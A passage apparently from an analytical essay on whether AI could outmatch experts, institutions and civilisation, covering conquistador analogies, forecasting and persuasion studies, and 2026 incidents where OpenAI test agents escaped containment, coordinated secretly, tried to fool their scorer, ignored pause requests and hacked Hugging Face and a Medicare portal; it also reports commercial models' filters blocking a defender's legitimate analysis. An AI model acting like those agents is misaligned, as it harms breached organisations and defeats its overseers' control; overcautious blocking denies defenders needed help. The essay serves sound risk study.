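Pizarro then ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who rebelled in 1536. Manco besieged Cuzco for ten months and wiped out four Spanish relief columns, but couldn't retake the city. He and his successors held a small state in the mountains until 1572. Meanwhile, the Spaniards fought one another. Pizarro's brother executed Almagro in 1538, and Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541.

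The 168 men captured a ruler in an afternoon, but subduing his empire took forty years, thousands more Spaniards and far larger armies of native allies. Similarly, an AI could gain control of one government and still fall far short of the civilisation bar.

### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

Cortés also took a ruler hostage, the Aztec emperor Montezuma, but one night in 1520 the people of the capital, Tenochtitlan, drove the Spaniards out, inflicting heavy losses. Fernando Cervantes, a historian interviewed in Mexico News Daily's *Historian’s book strives to better understand Mexico’s Spanish invaders*, thinks the Aztecs could have ended the invasion that night. The survivors found refuge in Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state hostile to the Aztecs. When Cortés attacked the capital again in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, so at most about one soldier in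 80 was Spanish. Cervantes credits Cortés with noticing that the city depended on imported supplies and cutting them off.

### What historians credit

Many historians credit the conquerors' skill much less than Kokotajlo does. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall disputes the story that a few outnumbered Spaniards quickly toppled great empires. According to a Publishers Weekly review, he argues that native allies so outnumbered the conquistadors that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives. He also rejects the idea that the Spaniards won by superior cunning, the part of Kokotajlo's explanation most relevant to AI. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports that Restall describes the Aztecs as accomplished diplomats and blames their defeat on disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel.

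Restall is harsher still in a later book about Cortés. According to HistoryNet, he calls Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was extremely lucky and merely survived a war among indigenous peoples that he had partly caused. Not everyone accepts Restall's approach. In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a Times Higher Education reviewer complained that Restall sometimes attacks comic-book versions of history that few readers believe.

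Bones from a cemetery near Lima give some support to the emphasis on native allies. Many of the people buried there probably died in the rebellion of 1536. NOVA's *The Producer's Story* reports that only three of 70 skeletons show clear signs of death by Spanish weapons. Bower's *Inca cemetery holds brutal glimpses of Spanish violence* describes five people who were probably injured by Spanish weapons and others who were probably attacked with Inca weapons. We can't tell from one cemetery who did most of the killing in a forty-year war, but we would expect these finds if native soldiers did much of the Spaniards' fighting.

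Other critics think Kokotajlo underestimates Spanish technology. A reader quoted the military historian Bret Devereaux, who argues that horses, steel, ocean-going ships, disciplined formations or disease could each have given almost any Old World farming society a probably overwhelming advantage. He says a Roman army that crossed the Atlantic 1,500 years earlier would have had many of the same advantages. Kokotajlo agreed that technology was the main factor, but pointed out in his talk that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Aztecs also came close to wiping out the expedition several times. Even so, if Devereaux is right, the conquests are poor evidence for what a modest edge can achieve.

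### How much disease did

Matthew Barnett argued that disease explained the American conquests better than technology or strategy. By some estimates, Old World diseases eventually killed 90–95% of the native population of the Americas. Barnett added that Europeans had equally good weapons in Africa but couldn't conquer most of it until the late 19th century, when they had quinine to treat malaria.

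Kokotajlo replied that if a small force can normally take over a region 10,000 times its size, and disease removes 90% of the region's strength, the force has still beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size. Barnett answered that a society which loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its power, because chains of command collapse and survivors go blind or starve. One reader, in a summary Barnett thought fairly accurate, suggested the loss of power might be 99.9% or more. At 99.9%, the conquerors would have beaten an opponent only ten times their size, which is much less surprising.

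The timing of the epidemics supports Kokotajlo. The 90% figure includes later epidemics, and the first one in the Andes probably killed between 30% and 50%. Atahualpa could still command a very large army when Pizarro arrived, so his state had not collapsed. In Mexico, Cortés seized Montezuma and allied with Tlaxcala before smallpox struck. Kokotajlo compared the losses to those of the Black Death in Europe, and doubted that small bands of foreign adventurers had taken over European kingdoms as a result.

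Historians also disagree about the epidemics themselves. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, discusses an article that called Mexico's 1520 outbreak mild. For Peru, *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993) treats smallpox's arrival before Pizarro as well documented, but the Interamerican Institute revisits an older diagnosis of bartonellosis, an infection native to the Andes. If that diagnosis is correct, Europeans did not cause the epidemic that helped Pizarro.

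Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that qualification after reading three history books. He had written down some of his expectations beforehand, in *predictions questions about conquistadors*, which makes his verdict more credible. But he was judging his own argument, and had earlier suggested that someone without a stake in the debate should do the reading.

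### Allies and the power behind them

Kokotajlo can accept much of what Restall says about allies. In his talk, he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. Pizarro's side grew from 168 people to about 150,000 in three years, which takes fewer than ten doublings. One reader compared this to an epidemic. Once a conqueror gains more people than he loses with each success, how far the conquest spreads depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on his initial advantage. No empire has ever grown this way until it covered the world. Another reader estimated that premodern empires rarely grew beyond about 60 million people, and that the Mongols reached about 110 million before their empire split.

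Exploiting an enemy's divisions is a strategic skill, and an AI that talked to millions of people might be very good at finding those with a grievance. But the Cañari and the Tlaxcalans already had armies and reasons to fight before any Spaniard arrived. Kokotajlo argues that if the Spaniards weren't especially cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because an AI would need less skill than he supposed. He is right about the AI's own abilities, but it also means that most of the strength that defeated these empires came from inside them, so an AI that won in the same way would have had a large part of humanity fighting on its side.

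The allies had plans of their own, and Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler used the quarrelling Spaniards and won. The Tlaxcalans got favoured treatment after the war, but Spain ended up ruling. One reason is that the Spaniards had an empire behind them. Kokotajlo says the conquests were more or less finished without support from home. That is truer of the capture of Atahualpa than of the forty years that followed. Manco destroyed four Spanish columns, but more Spaniards came, and he could never attack Spain. Cortés was acting illegally, but he could claim to represent a powerful king who would soon send reinforcements.

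An AI would have no homeland beyond its enemies' reach, though copies hidden on computers in many countries might let it try again after a defeat. It would also face better-informed opponents. Pizarro probably knew how Cortés had captured Montezuma, but Atahualpa seems to have known nothing about it, even though Cortés had landed in Mexico 13 years earlier. Today, governments would learn within hours if an AI took control of another country, unless it did so in secret.

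### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies cherry-picking his cases, arguing that three such conquests by people from the same small region within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence. He had expected to find a third case like Cortés and Pizarro, and found Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching. This is some evidence of a pattern, but a search for successful conquerors misses the failures. When someone at his talk asked about these, he said perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar.

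Hernando de Soto's failed expedition makes an unusually good comparison with Pizarro's. De Soto was with Pizarro at Cajamarca, and had ridden to Atahualpa's camp the day before the ambush. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men and more than 200 horses, over three times as many of each as Pizarro had at Cajamarca. He took chiefs hostage, as Pizarro had taken Atahualpa, but each chief ruled only a small territory, and capturing one gave him no control over the others. He died beside the Mississippi in 1542. About half of his men reached Mexico the following year, without treasure and without having founded a colony.

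De Soto had the same kinds of weapons as Pizarro, more soldiers and direct experience of the method, so the difference in their results probably came mainly from the target. Pizarro found an empire with one ruler to capture, a civil war to exploit and subject peoples eager to rebel. The modern world also has many divisions, but it has nearly 200 governments and no single ruler to capture.

We also can't infer from a few famous successes how often such attempts succeed. As in the AI trading contests, if enough contenders try, one can win even when each has little chance, and historians write mostly about the winners. If many AI systems made attempts over many years, one might also succeed, unless people improved their defences in response to earlier failures.

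The conquests also can't show what superior intelligence would achieve by itself. In handicap chess, the players differ only in skill and material, so we can measure how much of one makes up for the other. The conquistadors had several advantages at once, including steel, horses, ships, resistance to disease and experience of earlier conquests, so the effect of each is hard to separate. Nobody has shown that they were cleverer than the people they defeated, and Pizarro couldn't read. An AI might think far better than its opponents but start with none of the conquistadors' advantages, and no conqueror has been in that position.

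## Experiments that pit AI against skilled people and teams

Experimenters can give an AI and its human opponents the same task and compare the results. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that such tests could prove wrong. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. They think skilled people are already close to the irreducible error in both tasks.

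They were unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. These allowances matter because an AI might win mainly by being more patient than people.

### AI against a crowd of superforecasters

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

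*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)².

Here *N* is the number of questions, *pᵢ* is the probability given to event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. A program writes half of its questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half come from websites where people bet on events or forecast them. In October 2025 the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, while superforecasters had 0.081. Someone who gave a probability of about 68% to whatever later happened would score roughly the same as GPT-4.5, and someone who gave about 72%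 would roughly match the superforecasters.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had expected AI to catch up slightly later, in late 2026. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. Across all questions, the difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.41). The institute says the results fit equality better than an AI victory, because the margins of error overlap a great deal.

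Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It still counts as a single agent here because all its parts serve one goal.

The human forecasts in the comparison come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a re-analysis published under a pseudonym. The AI systems have been answering newer questions since then, and the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. The institute also uses the median of the superforecasters' answers. One reader of its October report thought this unfair to AI, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one of its members.

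Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the comparison is unfair to humans. The firm sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is reasonable. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives, and in randomised trials teams beat individuals. In the 2024 round they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The AI systems have therefore matched the combined opinion of a crowd, which is harder than matching one expert but probably easier than matching a team that discusses the questions.

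### Whether the AI systems beat the market

For each market question, ForecastBench also gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment suspects that AI systems mostly copy this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus tested this by calculating how well somebody would do by submitting the price unchanged. Of the 527 entries with enough results to judge, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better, once Dominus allowed for the few that would seem to beat it by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest.

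The institute's own test models did badly without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. Much of a respectable score can therefore come from other people's judgment. The result doesn't show that Cassi's system depends on copying, because the test models were basic and lacked the search tools of the leading entries. A hostile AI could also read market prices, but it might not have that help on questions nobody bets on, such as whether a particular official will report a bribe.

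Beating the market on interest-rate decisions, like beating it on share prices, is a form of the institution bar. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on American interest-rate decisions, partly by relying on it. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters did better. Before one meeting in September 2025, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. They were right, but the central bank makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so it takes a long time to build a convincing record.

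Some AI developers seem to make money from prediction markets. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the site's history, so it is weak evidence of how an ordinary AI bettor would do.

### AI against individuals and teams on Metaculus

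The forecasting website Metaculus runs a fairer contest, because humans and AI answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, casts doubt on earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters. Most of those claims relied on questions whose outcomes were already known, which raises the same hindsight problem as back-tests of trading.

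In these contests, a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters (Pros) competes with a team of the best AI forecasting programs (bots). The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that each team gave the actual outcome. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros won. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score about −20 if they gave the actual outcome a 57% chance and the Pros gave it 70%.

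| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest result is in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). The ten Pros finished ahead, but by too little to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). A rough calculation from that p-value gives a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so one side could still have a modest advantage that the contest was too small to detect.

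Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than a team of the ten best. Weak bots presumably lowered the average, and bots built on the same few language models probably share many errors.

The Metaculus Cup is a different contest, which anyone can enter as an individual. In the spring of 2026 the AI company Preseen came third. On 5 September an AI won a seasonal Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants answered questions such as whether an American state or a European Union country would restrict the building of data centres.

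A high rank in the Cup can overstate an entrant's skill, because many people answer only some of the questions. In summer 2025 a bot run by Metaculus finished 37th out of 551, but it was also 37th among the 51 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. The 2026 winner finished ahead of everyone, so partial participation can't explain its rank. But most of the people it beat had entered out of interest or for a share of a small prize, and luck matters a lot in a short tournament. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

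*Tetlock Among the Machines* attributes the AI systems' success more to speed and capacity than to judgment. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's electoral board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Its author says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they were prepared to make allowances for this kind of human limitation. But the allowance would not help an institution in a contest if it needed a forecast this afternoon, because its staff could not do a week's work in time.

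In one study of 991 people, those with an AI assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts that were 24–28% more accurate. Top human forecasters already use AI for research, so these contests partly compare AI with people who have AI. If the bots match those people, the people are adding little to the AI, as eventually happened in chess.

No result so far shows AI meaningfully outperforming a trained team, so the first prediction hasn't been refuted. But it looks much less secure than it did in mid-2025, when the bots were still losing by 20 points. If humans really are near the limit of what anyone can predict, the bots should stop improving at around their present level. Two close seasons are too few to tell whether the bots have reached a limit or are about to pass the Pros.

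### The persuasion experiments

AI has done better at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The team published its hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

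In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers assigned participants to a human or an AI at random and did not tell them which. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political, so the researchers could subtract any change in ratings that would have happened without persuasion.

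The researchers tried hard to find good human opponents. They held a four-round tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international contest, including four world champions and 11 continental champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to use, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000, with extra pay for doing well relative to the AI. The 19 professional canvassers in the third experiment had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour.

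| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in attitude | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI side was six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the researchers had told to rely on information. The best individual human in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect four points below the AI average. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of humans.

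Coaching helped only a little. For the second experiment, 43 debaters came back and spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

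### Speed as the source of the advantage

A debater needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write replies of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The AI seems to have won because it could fit more claims into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

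In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like a small advantage in speed than in quality. For the same number of words, the AI did no better than a well-prepared debater. An organisation could try to match its speed by having its own researchers write thousands of answers in advance for campaigners to paste into their messages. The experiments didn't test this, because copying and pasting was switched off to stop people from using AI. They also didn't let several people work together on one conversation. The experiments therefore show AI clearing the expert bar in written conversation, but they didn't test the institution bar.

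The result also suggests a defence. If a bank or ministry made its staff wait a day before acting on a long written argument, or discuss it with a colleague, the AI would lose some of the benefit of its speed. People can also refuse to have the conversation. The participants had volunteered and were paid to talk to a stranger, whereas an employee who receives 300 words of argument from an unknown sender may delete them. But people are less likely to refuse a conversation with an AI system that they trust and already talk to every day.

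Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers asked participants again in September 2026, typically about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. An AI that needed voters to support a policy for years would have to keep talking to them, but the fading would not matter if it only needed a technician to open a door that evening.

### Whether a donation tests the prediction

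In the fourth experiment, the researchers measured behaviour as well as opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus, talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of the bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

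Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more. Part of the difference came from people who would have donated anyway but gave more. The share of people who donated was only six percentage points higher with the AI. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

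This is strong evidence that AI can raise money in short written conversations, but Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted something else. In their essay, they had criticised an earlier set of tests in which AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity. People often donate by choice, so someone who donates after a conversation hasn't necessarily acted against their own interest. They may have wanted to help children and learned that a donation would do so. Giving up £1 they received minutes earlier is also a very small loss.

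A better test would ask people to do something they would regret once they understood it, such as giving a password to a thief or wiring their savings to a stranger. Doing this for real would be unethical, but researchers can use harmless imitations, as companies do when they send fake scam emails to their own staff. Human and AI persuaders would both have to attempt the same trick, because humans already succeed often enough to make fraud profitable. The second prediction is about whether AI would do meaningfully better. Hackenburg and colleagues have made that prediction less plausible but haven't tested it.

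An average effect on opinion is also a poor guide to what an AI would need in a takeover. It might need only a few accomplices, but everyone it approached could report it. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would help and one in 100 would report the approach, while the rest ignored it. If the AI approached people one after another, the chance that it found a helper before somebody reported it would be

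0.001/(0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9%.

The chance would rise to 23% if better persuasion tripled the number of helpers, or if the AI made people two-thirds less likely to report it, perhaps by choosing whom to approach. These numbers are invented, but they show why a persuader three times as effective as a professional might still be caught.

### Plans that run for longer

A forecast or a conversation takes minutes, while a plan to take over the world might take years. To choose between plans, an AI would have to answer conditional questions, such as how a government would respond if its largest bank failed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts the author spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters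 on conditional questions. A strategist also needs to know what an action would cause, which is even harder, because two events, such as an election result and a stock market crash, might often occur together without one causing the other.

In a 2015 study described by the Hindustan Times, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. If AI systems gained a similar lead over superforecasters, they would have much more time than their opponents to prepare for events. But the Metaculus contests can't show whether AI is gaining such a lead because, as Good Judgment notes, they use short-term questions.

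METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete alone. It times skilled people on tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is

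*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon has become hard to measure because the best systems now succeed at most of METR's tasks. Suppose the longest ten tasks each take people ten hours, and *β* is 1. The estimated horizon is about 23 hours for an AI that completes seven of them, 40 hours for one that completes eight, and 90 hours for one that completes nine. One lucky or faulty result can therefore double the estimate. Longer tasks would solve this, but somebody has to design them and pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each. Even a reliable horizon of several weeks would be evidence only about the expert bar, because a piece of software doesn't change its defences in response to the AI working on it.

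Running a business comes closer to strategy. In Vending-Bench, a simulation that the company Andon Labs published in 2025, an AI starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for months of simulated time. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one human who tried it, but its worst run lost money. Models sometimes misunderstood when a delivery would arrive and then acted on that mistake for the rest of the simulation. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the scores are out of date. The test still illustrates how, in any long plan, one uncorrected error can ruin months of good decisions.

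In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, making promises that nobody can enforce, and then all move at once. In 2022 Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 games online against 82 people. It scored more than twice their average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. The other players had not been told that one of them was an AI. Six players who unite can easily stop the seventh, but they had no special reason to unite against Cicero, and it did well largely by being a useful ally.

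The table sorts the tests by the bar they come closest to. None of the human opponents could seize the AI's resources or switch it off, so none of the tests reaches the civilisation bar.

| Test | Human side | Result for AI | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, all questions | Median of 39 superforecasters | About level | Between expert and institution |
| ForecastBench, market questions | Market price | No demonstrable win | Institution |
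| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Hundreds of individuals | First, second and fifth | Expert |
| Metaculus, summer 2026 | Team of ten Pros | About level | Institution, on a small scale |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions | Individual debaters and canvassers | Clear win | Expert |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Individual canvassers | Clear win | Expert |
| METR's time horizons | Skilled people, timed separately | Near the limit of the test | Expert |
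| Vending-Bench, 2025 | One person | Higher average, but unreliable | Below expert |
| Cicero, 2022 | Six other players in each game | Top tenth | Near expert |

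## What the incidents of 2026 show about institutional defences

Unlike the AI's opponents in those experiments, real organisations can lock an AI out or shut it down. In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into several of them. Two cases left enough records to measure how long the defenders took. In one, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, an agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme.

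The timeline draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's technical report, and emails and texts that an Australian minister released to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises those messages.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents on an OpenAI system | |
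| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | |
| 19 June | | An agent breaks into the portal |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents, but they let the test continue | |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over a shared service and shuts it down | |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet | |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | |
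| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces it to its own agents | |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all use of the main model involved | |
| 12 August | | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date |
| 10 September | | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare |
| 15 September | | The agency takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | | The prime minister's office hears of the breach |

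The Medicare breach happened before dawn on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California, so some accounts give the earlier date.

### Seven hundred agents and one mistaken belief

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at their best, and it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what went wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

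About 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model that OpenAI never intended to release. One copy acted as coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The copies therefore came close to being a single agent, although OpenAI found that some ignored requests to pause and interfered with others' work.

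The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they looked for a general way to fool the program scoring them. They worked out the correct answers within hours but believed that the scorer would check how they had found them. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents found their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

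Hundreds of agents spent days acting on a false belief about the test that one well-informed person could have corrected. One would expect this weakness in copies that make the same errors. The agents still broke into a technology company.

### Which institutions were outmatched, and for how long

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents outmatched OpenAI itself for longest. It took OpenAI almost ten weeks from the first note to understand what its agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's technical report, one team saw the messages in May and responders saw them again in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. The defenders were at a disadvantage in this case because their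 knowledge was scattered across teams, while the agents shared their discoveries on one board.

Hugging Face did better. The agents were active inside its systems for about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend, and the company detected them early in the week it announced the attack. Before announcing it, the company had closed the weaknesses they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and told the police. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

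According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorting through the company's security alerts helped reveal the intrusion. The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so it had to switch to an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. Defenders may therefore be less able to use the best AI than they expect, unless they prepare in advance.

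The agents' lack of stealth also helped the defenders. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report on a November talk by Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, describes a flood of simultaneous attempts, some clumsy, which soon made it clear that the attacker was not an ordinary human. An AI trying to stay hidden could have made fewer attempts.

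Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not detect the breach and learned of it 84 days later from OpenAI's email. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that without the email the breach "might not have been discovered", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also called it "not super-sophisticated". The portal was an old system that held no patient records, so the breach is weak evidence of how well Australia protects its most important computers.

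The email shows how an institution can overlook a sound warning. OpenAI sent it at 2.42 am to an address where the public can report security flaws, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. A weekend then passed before staff confirmed the flaw, and the portal went offline on the evening of the fifth day after the email arrived.

By then, OpenAI had known about the breach for at least four weeks. It told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*) and other outlets that it had notified the organisations concerned, and that the delay was due to checking the facts. That explanation is believable, but a hostile AI could do a great deal while a careful company checks its facts.

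The UK AI Security Institute also published a report in August on agents that went beyond what their testers had allowed. Wijk and colleagues cite it when noting that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. In one case from the institute's report, a software maintainer refused malicious code. A reviewer with the authority to reject a change doesn't need to outthink whoever wrote it, because refusing anything that looks doubtful is often enough. But the reviewer has to look closely. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent submitted a draft of malicious code with a harmless-sounding description.

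### What the agents kept

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of part of its systems and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. In Australia, the agent obtained summary health statistics and the names of internal files. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

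No published account describes agents that ended up with money, rented computers or human helpers. The agents had gained a good deal of control but lost it once people looked for them. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 file stores that agents had used for messages. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down every copy of the main model's family, but it found one more on 29 July.

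One episode from 19 July is less reassuring. Agents running on a different OpenAI model, who had not taken part in the original break-in, used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. Later agents can therefore benefit from an earlier group's break-in unless the defenders find everything that group left behind.

Even so, the agents ran only on OpenAI's hardware, and OpenAI could stop them without asking anyone. The escaped AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario, which have a headquarters in rented buildings, would be much harder to switch off. The incidents therefore provide evidence about whether AI agents can break into institutions, but very little about whether they could survive once people noticed them.

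### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models, moved the research model into restricted storage and stopped work on models derived from it. By the end of September it had reportedly also shelved a planned release. These steps slowed the company in a competitive industry, so it evidently took the attack seriously.

The most useful response may have been the search for other cases. OpenAI began reviewing billions of past training and test runs, which is how it discovered the Medicare breach. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review, using about 7,000 AI chips, and had notified over 100 organisations around the world. Because Hugging Face had noticed one intrusion, companies it had never heard from could learn of others.

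This matters a great deal for an AI that has to break into many places. If each break-in has an independent probability *q* of alerting somebody in time, the chance that *n* of them all go unnoticed is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

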